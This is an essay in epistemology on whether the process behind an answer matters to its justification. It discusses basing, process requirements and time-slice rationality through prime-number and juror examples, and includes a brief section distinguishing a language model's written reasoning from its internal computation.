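# Whether the reasoning behind a model's answer matters to its justification, or only the answer does

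## The question and the terms it needs

An answer can be true and well supported even if the person who gave it reached it by bad reasoning. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, disagree about how much this matters. Some value good reasoning only as a means to the right beliefs, so in their view someone who had those beliefs without reasoning would lose nothing. Others think that reasoning well is part of what makes a belief rational. The dispute is about human thinkers, but it also bears on anyone who gets an answer from an AI model and wonders whether they should care how the model reached it.

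### One claim and three people who make it

Three people correctly claim that 2^31 − 1, which is 2,147,483,647, is prime, meaning that no whole number divides it except 1 and itself. The first has divided it by every prime up to 46,340 and found a remainder each time. The second remembers seeing it in a table of primes. The third decided that heads would mean "prime", then tossed a coin and got heads.

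The divider can stop at 46,340 because a number that is not prime has at least one prime factor no larger than its square root. Two factors above 46,340 would multiply to at least 46,341 × 46,341, or 2,147,488,281, which is too big. So the divisions, a little under 4,800 of them, are a proof, provided the divider made no mistakes.

All three have counterparts in the history of the number. In *Extract of a Letter from the Elder Mr. Euler to Mr. Bernoulli*, Euler reported a proof that took far less work than the divider's. Any divisor of 2^31 − 1 must have the form 248n + 1 or 248n + 63, so he tried only the primes of those forms up to 46,339. Fewer than 400 numbers in that range have either form. The theorem behind this shortcut appears in PrimePages' *Mersenne Primes*, a reference page on primes of the form 2^n − 1. If p and q are odd primes and q divides 2^p − 1, then q is one more than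 a multiple of 2p and differs by one from a multiple of 8. For p = 31, the first condition leaves remainders of 1, 63, 125 and 187 on division by 248, and only 1 and 63 also meet the second.

The recaller's table could be the one on the same page. The coin-tosser has a rough counterpart in Pietro Cataldi, also described on PrimePages. By 1603 he had correctly verified that 2^17 − 1 and 2^19 − 1 are prime, and he then claimed that 2^n − 1 is also prime for n = 23, 29, 31 and 37. He was right only about 31, whereas coin tosses would get two of the four right on average. In 1644 Marin Mersenne, the French monk these primes are now named after, put 31 on his own list, along with 67 and 257, for which 2^n − 1 is not prime. His contemporaries could see that he had not tested every number on the list, and he admitted it.

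Three questions about the divider, the recaller and the coin-tosser are easy to confuse. Does the evidence support the claim? Did the person reach it well? May someone who hears it from that person rely on it?

Whether the coin-tosser has support for the claim depends on what else she knows. Suppose she once studied the recaller's table and would remember the entry if she tried, but she cannot be bothered and tosses a coin instead. Then all three people have good evidence for the claim, and only the coin-tosser has reached it badly. If she had never studied the table, she would have both poor evidence and a poor method, and the example could not separate the two faults.

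Reliance is different again, because all three say the same sentence. A listener who hears only "it's prime" can't tell the divider from the coin-tosser. Doing thousands of long divisions by hand leaves many chances for error, so a listener who doesn't know how careful the divider was might even do better to trust the recaller and a well-checked table. A listener with a computer can test the number and then accept what the coin-tosser said, but is then relying on the test and hardly on her.

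Much of the confusion in this area comes from answering one of these questions in place of another. Someone who says "It's true, so who cares how she got it?" answers a question about method with a fact about the claim. Someone who says "She only tossed a coin, so there is no reason to believe it" makes the reverse mistake, since the coin is a bad reason but the table is still a good one. It is a subtler mistake to say "He worked it out properly, so you can take his word for it", because this ignores everything the listener would first have to find out about him.

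### Outputs, processes and requirements

An output is the answer or action that a person or system produces, considered apart from how they reached it. The process is the causal sequence of states that led to the output. The divider, the recaller and the coin-tosser reach the same output by different processes.

Philosophers of rationality usually frame their theories as sets of requirements that a thinker must meet to be fully rational. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a synchronic requirement as one about how things ought to be at a time, and a diachronic requirement as one about how they ought to be across time. The things here are a thinker's beliefs, intentions, and degrees of confidence, together called attitudes. A ban on believing both that 2^31 − 1 is prime and that 3 divides it is synchronic, since a thinker could break it in an instant. The standard diachronic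 example is conditionalization, a rule for changing one's confidence on learning something new. Suppose that before opening the table the recaller is 95 per cent confident that the number is prime on the supposition that the table lists it. If the recaller then finds it listed and learns nothing else, the recaller should become 95 per cent confident that it is prime.

Conditionalization relates a thinker's earlier confidence to their later confidence, regardless of what happened in between. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, pointed out that a suitable series of lightning strikes to the head could shift a thinker's confidence to exactly the right new values, and the thinker would then have satisfied the rule. We therefore need a narrower term. A process requirement is a diachronic requirement that governs a causal process such as reasoning, and not merely a change of attitude.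 The lightning victim's confidence changes as conditionalization requires, but without any reasoning that a process requirement could govern.

Niko Kolodny distinguishes state requirements, which demand that someone "be a certain way at a given time", from process requirements, which demand that someone "do something over time" (quoted in Fink 2011, *Are There Process-Requirements of Rationality?*). Kolodny has argued that all rational requirements may be process requirements. Fink adds an imaginary test: a requirement concerns a state if a photograph could show what it demands, and a process if only a film could. A photograph could show someone holding two contradictory beliefs, but it would take a film to show someone trying one prime after another. The test does not exclude the lightning strike, because a film of it would also show change, so Podgorski's causal condition is still needed.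 Fink uses the distinction to argue that rationality contains no process requirements, because nobody could satisfy one, but people who reject his argument can still use his test.

This literature often refers to an ideal agent, an imagined agent who has unlimited time, memory and computation and meets every requirement of rationality. Brian Hedden is the leading defender of the idea that all fundamental requirements are synchronic. Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, a sceptical review of Hedden's book *Reasons Without Persons*, quotes him as holding that "arguably, ideally rational agents are certain of all a priori facts", that is, of everything one can know without observation. Hedden's reason is that any agent's evidence already entails such facts. Arithmetic is the textbook case of the a priori, so an ideal agent of this sort would already know the arithmetical facts about 2,147,483,647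 without dividing it by anything.

If everybody's evidence supports every truth of arithmetic, then the coin-tosser's answer had full support before she saw a table. Many readers will find that hard to accept as an account of what a human has reason to believe. Giving her a half-remembered table avoids having to settle whether it is right.

Epistemologists say that a thinker has propositional justification for a claim when she has good enough reasons to believe it, whether or not she believes it for those reasons. She has doxastic justification, or a well-founded belief, when she believes the claim for good reasons and in the right way. Basing is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which she holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Alice, whose evidence gives her justification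 to believe that house prices will go up, although she has never put that evidence together. The coin-tosser also has good reasons that she doesn't use, but unlike Alice, she has formed the belief they support.

### Three views of the coin-tosser

On the output-only view, an answer's justification depends only on whether the available evidence supports it, not on how anyone reached it. The coin-tosser has the same table as the recaller, so her answer is just as justified. Few people defend the view in this bare form. Silva perhaps comes closest in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, which challenges the requirement that a doxastically justified belief rest on the thinker's good reasons. But someone can reject that requirement and still accept other conditions on how a person comes to hold a belief.

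Hedden holds the instrumental view that requirements on reasoning matter only because following them tends to produce the right attitudes. In *Doxastic Processes and Responsibility* (2015), a chapter of the book that Lenman reviews, he describes reasoning as "merely a self-help tool for cognitively limited agents". *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), his reply to Podgorski, allows that there might be requirements on processes, as long as they derive from more fundamental synchronic ones. On this view, the coin-tosser meets the fundamental requirement, because her belief when she announces it is the one her evidence supports. But her method was bad, because a fair coin gives the wrong verdict on a number half the time. An instrumentalist may even agree that her belief is not well founded, since Hedden allows for doxastic justification as a derivative notion, explained in terms of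 the synchronic requirements.

On the constitutive view, reasoning well is part of what it is for a belief or action to be rational or well founded. The coin-tosser's belief is therefore defective regardless of how often coin tosses give wrong answers. Lenman gives the example of Professor Lucky, who forms every belief and makes every decision at random but, by luck, gets all of them right throughout her life. Lenman thinks it obvious that she is not rational. Podgorski's view is close to this one. He holds that some rational requirements apply to reasoning itself, and that a thinker's attitudes at single moments do not settle whether she has met them.

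An instrumentalist denies only that process matters for its own sake, and still has good reason to care about it, because it affects whether the answer is right. People sometimes confuse this with the output-only view, which holds that process is irrelevant. Suppose someone testing whether a number is prime skips possible prime divisors whenever the arithmetic looks tedious. Euler also skipped most of the primes below 46,340, but the instrumentalist can explain why only the careless tester reasoned badly. None of the primes Euler skipped could have divided his number, whereas the careless tester might have skipped one that did.

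The two views are harder to tell apart when someone who doesn't know the theorem happens to try exactly the primes Euler tried, on a whim. Those divisions settle the question for this number, whoever performs them. A defender of the constitutive view can still say that Euler reasoned better, because he knew why he could skip the other primes. An instrumentalist has to look for the difference elsewhere, probably in how the two people would do on later numbers, since a person who skips primes on a whim will eventually skip a divisor.

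### What a language model adds

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Each run is a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers, and the results depend on a great many stored values, which developers adjust beforehand by training the program on large amounts of text. Many current models produce text that works through the problem before they give an answer. This text is called the model's written reasoning, or its chain of thought.

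The written reasoning and the internal computation are different things. Every word of the writing comes out of the computation, and it then goes back in as part of the text to continue, so the writing can influence the answer. But it is no transcript of the arithmetic that produced it. Suppose that a user asks a model whether 2^31 − 1 is prime, and the model produces several lines of trial division followed by "yes". The number is famous, partly because it is the largest value that a signed 32-bit integer can hold in a computer, and the training text very likely contained many statements that it is prime. The computation might have been heading for "yes" on the strength of those statements before the first line of division appeared. In that case the text would resemble the divider's work while the process was closer to the recaller's. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree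 to which written reasoning reports what actually led the model to its answer, and only experiments can measure it. (Engineers often call everything a model emits its output. In the sense defined above, only the answer is the output.)

Whether a language model has beliefs is an open question, but most of what a user wants to know does not depend on it. A user can ask whether the evidence supports the claim that 2^31 − 1 is prime without attributing a belief or any other attitude to the model. Whether a listener may rely on the answer depends on such things as how often the model is right about similar questions and whether the listener can check. Whether the model reached the answer well can be understood in two senses, and only the second requires the model to have a belief. In the first sense, a programmer can ask whether the computation is a sound test for primes, as one might ask about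 a pocket calculator, and find that it missed a possible divisor. The second sense is the one that applies to the coin-tosser. To say that the model's answer is not well founded in this sense is to make a claim about a belief and the model's reasons for holding it, which requires a case for thinking that the model has that belief.

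## Believing or acting for the reasons one has

The coin-tosser had a good reason to believe that 2^31 − 1 is prime, but it played no part in her believing it. Epistemologists usually make this point with jurors. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, describes two jurors at a trial where there is substantial evidence that the defendant is innocent. One juror concludes from this evidence that he is innocent. The other hears the same evidence and remains undecided. Being superstitious, he reads in his horoscope that he should see the best in people today, and so comes to believe, correctly, that the defendant is innocent.

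The second juror has propositional justification for his verdict but not doxastic justification, because he doesn't base it on the evidence he heard. Silva and Oliveira report in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* that most epistemologists take doxastic justification to be propositional justification plus basing.

With this formula, a philosopher can first work out what the evidence supports, without thinking about anyone's psychology, and then ask whether a given person believes it because of that evidence. But the formula requires only that the belief rest on the good reasons, and does not specify how the thinker gets from the reasons to the belief.

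### Good reasons badly used

Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (2010), argues that this omission makes the formula false. He imagines two more jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, who both know that the defendant had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses put him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper judges that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, and concludes that he is guilty. Miss Improper draws the same conclusion from the same facts, but her only reason for thinking that they make his guilt likely is a reading of tea leaves. Unlike the horoscope reader, she uses the evidence, but Turri holds that her belief is still not doxastically justified.

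Someone might object that Miss Improper has an extra, bad reason, and amend the formula so that the belief must rest only on the good reasons. Turri replies that people seldom believe anything only for good reasons, so the amended formula would hardly ever apply. He also gives a counterexample in which Ponens and Lacy each know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. From these two premises alone, each concludes that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Lacy uses a rule that leads from any two premises to any conclusion, so he could also have concluded that the Pistons would win.

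A fuller account of basing doesn't make Lacy's belief look any better. Turri stipulates that the premises cause both men's conclusions in the normal way, and that both men think the premises are an excellent reason. Similarly, suppose someone inherits the divider's complete list of remainders, sees that none of them is zero, and concludes that the number is prime because he thinks any number that survives a thousand divisions must be prime. The list proves that the number is prime, but his rule would also count as prime a composite number whose smallest prime factor lay beyond the first thousand primes.

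Silva and Oliveira consider amending the formula to require proper basing, which would then need an account of what makes basing proper. Perhaps Miss Improper goes wrong because she has, or ought to have, evidence that tea leaves are unreliable. They support this idea with another juror, Miss Stubborn, who reasons exactly as Miss Proper does. But Sherlock Holmes, whom she knows to be a far better judge of evidence, has just told her that the facts do not make guilt likely. Holmes is mistaken. Miss Stubborn admits that he is more likely to be right than she is, but she keeps her belief anyway. Her belief does seem badly held, although some philosophers would say that Holmes's opinion removed her propositional justification, in which case the original formula already gives the right result. The diagnosis also doesn't obviously cover Lacy, who correctly thinks that his premises are an excellent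 reason for his conclusion.

### Causes, and causes of the wrong kind

Most theories of basing are causal, meaning they hold that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason produced the belief or helps to sustain it. Schönherr (2022), in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, gives the main argument for them, which he traces to Donald Davidson's work on action. A person's reasons for a belief explain why she holds it, and a reason can explain this only if it is part of the belief's causal history. For example, the horoscope explains why the superstitious juror thinks the defendant is innocent.

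When people have forgotten how they came to believe something, it matters whether a belief can be based on the reason that produced it or only on a reason that still sustains it. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that tigers are native to Asia, which most people cannot remember learning. If the reason that produced the belief is enough, the belief is based on a reason they no longer have. If the reason must still sustain the belief, they need a different one, such as that things they feel this sure of have usually turned out to be true.

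Both versions face the problem of deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes a belief in the wrong way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. Flustered, he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. The first belief helped cause the second, but nobody would call it his reason for holding the second.

Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes as bases. The pain directly causes the belief about the leg and the sighting of Sylvia does not, so only the pain is a basis. The divider infers from thousands of separate results that no prime up to 46,340 divides the number, and from that belief concludes that the number is prime. Oddly, McCain's theory implies that the conclusion of such long reasoning is based only on the belief just before it, and not on the divisions. McCain replies that the conclusion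 still depends on the divisions, even if they are not its basis.

Ru Ye instead requires that the thinker believe the reason supports the conclusion, and that the reason cause the conclusion because of this belief. The man with the tea has no such belief about Sylvia. But small children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any idea of evidential support, so Ye's condition may be too demanding. In a later paper, Turri proposed that a belief is held for a reason only if the way the reason causes it manifests one of the thinker's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning by modus ponens. Dropping a cup manifests no such trait. This solution seems to have the fewest problems of the three, but it doesn't distinguish Ponens from Lacy, whose rule may also be a habit.

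### The superstitious lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer described a case that he took to show that basing needs no causation. The evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven of eight murders, and everyone thinks he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves his client innocent of that murder, and recognizes that it does. But he so badly wants to think that the killer of all eight victims has been found that the reasoning could never have convinced him by itself, and only the cards sustain his belief.

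Lehrer held that the reasoning nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If so, and if knowledge requires belief based on good reasons, then the lawyer's belief is based on reasoning that neither produced nor sustains it. Alvin Goldman replied, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the more clearly he imagines the cards alone causing the belief, the less it seems to him that the lawyer knows anything. Other defenders of causal theories point out that the lawyer was lucky, since a different draw of the cards would have left him in error. Turri adds that even if Lehrer is right, the case shows at most that causation is unnecessary for basing, and causation of the right kind could still be sufficient.

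Marshall Swain tried to agree with Lehrer while keeping the link between reasons and causation. On his counterfactual theory, a belief can also rest on a reason that would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Suppose the cards had never persuaded the lawyer, but he had still found the reasoning and believed in his client's innocence. He could not then have wished to think the client guilty, because that wish would have blocked the belief. Without the wish, the reasoning would have caused the belief, so his actual belief rests on the reasoning.

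The theory gives the result Swain wanted about the lawyer, but it seems to count too many things as reasons. Joseph Tolliver gives the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the period, the time of one swing. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But she also knows how to calculate length from period. If she had held both beliefs without measuring the length, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to count the period as a basis for her belief about the length. Turri objects, in a comparison that Schönherr repeats, that a baseball pitcher who sits in the clubhouse all game has not helped his team win, even if he would have pitched and won had the starter been unavailable. Swain also allows a reason to be a basis by actually causing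 a belief, so he has to exclude deviant chains like everyone else.

Doxastic theories require a belief about the reason instead of a causal connection to it. On Tolliver's version, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the thinker regards the reason as evidence for it and would have raised her estimate of its likelihood on first learning of the reason. This deals with both test cases, as long as Lehrer is right about the second. The man with the tea doesn't regard seeing Sylvia as evidence that his leg hurts, and the lawyer does regard the reasoning as evidence of innocence. But believing that something is a good reason doesn't seem to be enough. Ezekiel, another character in the encyclopedia entry, belongs to a cult and accepts whatever its leader tells him. When the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel accepts this, but that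 doesn't make his belief that it rained on Tuesday rest on his belief in God. Doxastic theories also leave out young children and anyone whose reasons are unconscious.

On Keith Korcz's mixed theory, a belief can be based on a reason either because the reason suitably causes it or because the person believes the reason is a good one. In the second case, this further belief must come from both the reason and the original belief. Ezekiel's belief therefore doesn't count as based on his reason, because he got the further belief from the cult leader, but the lawyer's does. Critics object that two alternative conditions do not explain what basing is. Korcz replies that people take account of evidence in both ways, by responding to it and by reflecting on it.

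Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, also gives reflection a central place, but for a different reason. He objects to treating what a person says about her reasons as a report on hidden psychological facts. When someone is asked why she believes something, she usually considers what supports it rather than her own history, and by answering sincerely she commits herself to those reasons. If they turn out to be bad, she has to find better ones or give up the belief, even if something else may be causing it. Suppose the foreman asks the juror who read the horoscope for his reasons, and the juror goes back over the testimony and sincerely commits himself to it. On Leite's view, he can make the testimony his reason there and then, whereas on a causal theory it is a further question whether the testimony has replaced the horoscope as the cause of his belief. Leite has a good point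 about responsibility, since a juror answers for the reasons he gives. But the foreman may also want to know whether the juror would have changed his mind if the testimony had gone the other way, and the juror's sincerity doesn't settle that.

### A belief that no reason causes

Schönherr thinks that the argument over the lawyer has reached deadlock, because anyone who sides with Lehrer has to overlook the lawyer's luck and his faith in the cards. He offers a different case, in which Judy, a juror, decides that the defendant is guilty as soon as she sees his strange moustache. She then listens closely to the trial, which proves him guilty, and acquires two dispositions. She would revise her belief if she lost some of the evidence, for instance if the murder weapon turned out to be a toy. And if he shaved off the moustache, she would go on believing him guilty because of the evidence. As things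 are, the moustache is the only cause of her belief, and neither disposition is triggered. Schönherr claims that her belief is doxastically justified even though no reason for it is among its causes.

Schönherr compares the evidence to a thermostat installed during mild weather, which monitors the room and would turn on the heating if the temperature fell, but has not yet had to. Evidence can control a belief in the same way without yet having acted on it. He argues that Judy would gain nothing if her evidence began to sustain her belief as well. A manager who watches over a flourishing shop, ready to step in, deserves credit even if she never has to, and she would not earn more by interfering needlessly.

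If he is right, defenders of causal theories must give up either the causal account of basing or the requirement that a justified belief rest on reasons. They might reply that Judy is not psychologically possible. She convicted a man for his moustache before she heard any evidence, so it is unclear why learning that the weapon was a toy would now lead her to acquit him, when he still has the moustache. If the evidence could change her belief in this way, perhaps it already helps to sustain it. Schönherr answers that this is a matter for empirical research, and cites theories on which the brain predicts what it will perceive and uses incoming signals mainly to correct its errors. These theories make his arrangement a serious possibility for perception, but they hardly show that jurors form beliefs this way. Even if Judy is possible, her case does not support the output-only view, because her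 justification depends on how her belief would respond to changes in the evidence. The horoscope reader may have no such dispositions, even though he reaches the same verdict as the juror who listened.

### Which kind of justification comes first

The standard formula starts with propositional justification and defines doxastic justification in terms of it. This order suits evidentialism, the view in Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) that the quality of a believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. On this view, the evidence determines which attitude is right, and how the thinker came to hold it is a separate matter.

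Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, took the opposite approach. He considered Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so Nelson's belief was bound to be true, but it is plainly not justified. Goldman concluded that any principle of justification will fail if it places no condition on what causes the belief. He therefore began with beliefs that people actually hold, and called them justified when a reliable process produced them. This is ex post justification, his counterpart to doxastic justification, and he used it to define ex ante justification, his counterpart to propositional justification. A person is ex ante justified in believing something if she has available a reliable way of forming beliefs that, applied to her present state of mind, would soon lead her to believe it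 with ex post justification.

Turri also explains propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification, but without relying on reliability. He proposes that when a claim is propositionally justified for someone, it is because she has at least one way of coming to believe it that would make her belief doxastically justified. Ponens and Lacy both have good reason to expect a Spurs win because any normal adult who knew what they know could competently reason to that conclusion. Turri does not claim that having such a way is always enough for propositional justification. A logic student who could prove a certain law, but hasn't yet, has a way of coming to believe justifiably that he has proved it, though he has no justification for believing that now.

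The order of explanation determines whether we can say what the evidence supports for a thinker without mentioning a process. On the evidentialist order, the coin-tosser's half-remembered table supports the claim that the number is prime, and we ask what she did with it only afterwards. On the order that Goldman and Turri prefer, she has justification for the claim because she could remember the entry and believe the claim on that basis. Good ways of reaching a belief then help explain what she has reason to believe, even though she used none of them. An output-only view that appeals to the available evidence would therefore rely implicitly on facts about process.

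Turri himself raises the hardest case for his proposal. Ron knows two things that together entail that his country ought not to start a certain war, but years of partisan broadcasting have left him psychologically unable to believe this, though he still seems to have good reason to. Turri suggests that we set Ron's disability aside and judge him by what a normal adult could do. But this standard doesn't work for Cedric, the world's best logician, who can easily prove theorems no normal adult could, so he has to be judged by his own usual performance. Changing the standard between the two cases looks a little ad hoc.

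A further question is what makes some ways of reasoning good. Modus ponens is a good rule because its premises always support its conclusion, and Lacy's rule is a bad one because its premises usually don't. If that is the whole explanation, support between claims is more basic than good reasoning, as evidentialists would expect. Goldman can avoid this result by saying that processes are good because they tend to produce true beliefs. Turri, who speaks of competent performance, would need to say what makes a performance competent.

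Evidentialists also face difficulties. Silva and Oliveira report an argument by Hilary Kornblith that draws on psychological research, which suggests that people don't follow the rules of probability when they generalize from experience. If a belief is well founded only when it rests on reasons that meet such standards, then few of our everyday generalizations are well founded. Kornblith prefers to start with the processes people actually use and ask how well they work. Silva and Oliveira note that this would make justification partly a matter for empirical psychology, and that reasons would seem to no longer be central to epistemology.

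Another difficulty arises if ideal rationality determines what a person has justification to believe. *Ideal rationality and the relation between propositional and doxastic justification* argues that this view fits badly with the common assumption that doxastic justification requires propositional justification, because together they imply that some plausible attitudes are unjustified. The recaller may hold one such attitude. With only a table to go on, and knowing that tables contain misprints, the recaller is 95 per cent confident that 2^31 − 1 is prime. That seems a sensible response to the table, but Hedden's ideal agent would be certain, so the recaller's confidence could not be well founded if both assumptions hold.

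### Acting for the right reasons

The distinction between having a reason and being moved by it also applies to actions. Moore gives the example of a coach who has two reasons to send his daughter onto the field: it is her turn to play, and he would love her to score the winning goal. He never shows favouritism, so only the first reason moves him. In 1963, Davidson proposed that people act for a reason when having that reason causes them to act. He later described his own deviant chain, in which a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber realizes that he could achieve this by loosening his grip, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they give him reason to make, but he does not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

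The shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) intentionally charges an inexperienced customer the same fair price as everyone else, but he does so because honesty is good for business. Kant denies that this act has moral worth. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), hold that an act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. The shopkeeper's price is right because overcharging would take advantage of the customer, but he doesn't charge it for that reason, so his act fails their test.

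A follower of Kant can object that this gives credit to too many actions. A person might help others out of sympathy, without thinking that helping is right, and sympathy leads to right action only by accident. Arpaly replies with the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. If Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, he is responding to what makes the act right, so it is no accident that he does the right thing. Requiring him also to think of helping Jim as his duty would deny him credit because of a false moral theory he learned from the adults around him.

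The comparison with action can also count against the view that justification depends on basing. Someone who pulls a child from the water, planning to harm the child years later, has a vile reason, but the rescue is still permissible. Silva and Oliveira describe an argument that Silva had earlier raised without endorsing. If "justified" means "permitted" for beliefs as it does for acts, then a belief can be justified however bad the reasons for which someone holds it. Oliveira replies that people choose their actions but not their beliefs, so calling a belief justified measures it against an ideal, traditionally that of "believing the right thing for the right reason". This will not satisfy philosophers who think of responding to reasons as a kind of agency. But the comparison can also be drawn differently, so that the shopkeeper's fair price corresponds to a verdict that the evidence supports,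 and moral worth corresponds to well-foundedness. The horoscope reader is then in the same position as the shopkeeper, since each gets the right result for the wrong reason.

### What the verdict leaves open

The two jurors in Moore's example return the same verdict, so the verdict alone doesn't show which one has a well-founded belief. A transcript of the trial would not help, since both heard the trial. Even a juror may be unable to tell whether his own belief is well founded. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a "debasing demon" who leaves a person's beliefs true and her reasons good, but makes her believe on the basis of a guess or a wish while it seems to her that she is following the evidence. Philosophers dispute whether such a demon is possible, but people can be wrong about why they believe something even without one.

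It is less clear why the difference should matter. Bondy and Pritchard (2018), in *Propositional epistemic luck, epistemic risk, and epistemic justification*, accept that, given the same good evidence, a properly based belief is no likelier to be true than an improperly based one. They argue that the fault in the improperly based belief is a kind of luck. In their example, which Schönherr retells, Helen believes there is ice cream in the freezer because she has an irrational fear of living in a world where there is none. Her trustworthy flatmate has told her that there is some, so she has good evidence. But she would have believed it anyway, so she is lucky that her evidence supports her belief. Schönherr objects that this luck can remain even when the evidence helps cause the belief. If the flatmate's word and the fear both sustained Helen's belief, she would still have held it had the flatmate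 said nothing.

If the only fault in a badly based belief is that it agrees with the evidence by luck, an instrumentalist can explain why basing matters. Beliefs that do not respond to the evidence will eventually stop agreeing with it. This explanation would suit Hedden, who treats doxastic justification as derivative. To test it, suppose that the superstitious juror's horoscope comes from an astrologer who secretly reads the court transcripts every night and writes whatever the evidence supports. The juror does not know this and trusts the stars. His verdict no longer agrees with the evidence by luck, because different evidence would have led to a different horoscope. If his belief is now well founded, basing may matter only as a way of keeping beliefs in line with the evidence. If it is still badly held, well-foundedness is a standard in its own right. The theories of basing do not settle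 which is correct.

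## The case that reasoning is only a means to the right beliefs

If basing matters only because it keeps beliefs in line with the evidence, the same may be true of reasoning in general. John Broome gives reasoning roughly this role in *Synchronic Requirements and Diachronic Permissions* (2015), where he describes it as the activity by which people come to satisfy synchronic requirements. He thinks reasoning itself is subject to permissions, not requirements.

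Suppose a traveller believes that today is Sunday and that no ferry runs on Sundays, but has not concluded that there is no ferry today. If she cares whether there is one, she breaks a synchronic requirement, because she believes both premises but not the conclusion that obviously follows. Rationality permits her to fix this by inferring the conclusion from the premises. It doesn't require her to make that inference, since she could also satisfy the requirement by giving up one of the premises. But this doesn't permit her to stop believing it is Sunday just because she wants to sail.

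Broome thus keeps some standards for reasoning itself, in the form of permissions, and he finds no systematic relation between these permissions and the requirements. This makes it puzzling why people who reason as permitted should generally satisfy the requirements. It is less puzzling for Hedden, because he thinks ways of reasoning are good only insofar as they lead people to satisfy the requirements.

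### Time-slice rationality

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who changes his mind several times a day about how to interpret quantum mechanics, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference who defend a dozen rival interpretations do not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists at the conference may have different evidence from one another, whereas Frank's evidence does not change. If they all had the same evidence, they would have to agree too. Hedden therefore rejects the explanation that people must agree with their earlier selves in a way that they need not agree with one another.

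A time-slice is a person as she is at a single moment. Hedden (2017), in *Summary*, a short account of his book, sees no difference in kind, as far as rationality is concerned, between the relationship of one person's time-slices to each other and the relationship between two different people. His theory has two theses, Synchronicity and Impartiality. Synchronicity is the thesis that what attitudes a person ought to have at a time does not directly depend on her attitudes at other times. The past can still matter through its effects on her present state of mind, such as her memories. Impartiality is the thesis that, in determining what she ought to believe, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

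Impartiality conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, according to which people ought to adopt now the beliefs they expect to have later. Sometimes this is good advice. A patient who learns that the letter on her desk will make her optimistic about her health should be optimistic before she opens it. But someone who expects to believe, once drunk, that she can drive home safely should not believe it now. Hedden argues that the difference depends on whether the later self will have more evidence and judge it rationally. The same test applies to deferring to a weather forecaster, so he replaces Reflection with a principle of deference to experts, whether they are other people or one's later self.

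Neither thesis explains what is wrong with Frank. If his evidence permitted belief in any of several interpretations, he could adopt a different one at each meal without breaking a synchronic requirement. Hedden therefore adds Uniqueness, the claim that for any body of total evidence there is exactly one rational set of beliefs and degrees of confidence. If Uniqueness is true, Frank has the wrong attitude for most of the day, whichever attitude his evidence supports.

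Uniqueness is controversial. Gideon Rosen objects that reasonable jurors, and reasonable palaeontologists, can disagree about the same evidence. Hedden replies that jurors who sit through the same trial still differ in their memories and background knowledge, so their total evidence differs. He adds that if two jurors did have the same evidence and disagreed, at least one would fall short of ideal rationality, but might still be as reasonable as most people. He also argues that anyone who rejects Uniqueness must see her own opinions as arbitrary, because different starting assumptions could have led her to different but equally rational opinions. When considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power favour different theories, he suggests that the rational response is to be undecided over a range of probabilities rather than to pick one.

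These replies make it hard to refute Uniqueness by example, but they don't show which attitude is the rational one. Hedden's weaker alternative, which doesn't need Uniqueness, is that a person at any given moment ought not to be disposed to abandon her current opinions for others. He admits that this would sometimes allow dramatic changes of mind, since people don't always act on their dispositions.

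### Synchronic conditionalization

Hedden expresses the theory in terms of credences, or degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Let P be the one rational prior, a function that gives the probability each claim has before any evidence comes in. Let E be a person's total evidence at time t. Her credence in a claim H should then be:

credence at t in H = P(H given E)

Hedden calls this rule synchronic conditionalization. Ordinary conditionalization starts from the credences the person had before she learned something, whereas his rule always starts from P and uses only her current evidence.

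Suppose a juror must decide whether a van turned left at a junction, and the rational prior probability that it did is 0.5. A witness who is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever way the van went, says that it turned left. The probability that the van turned left and the witness says so is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probability that it did not turn left and the witness says it did is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Given the testimony, the probability that the van turned left is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Both rules give this result.

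The juror then completely forgets the testimony and that she ever had an opinion about the van. Later a second witness, who is as accurate as the first and has not spoken to him, also says that the van turned left.

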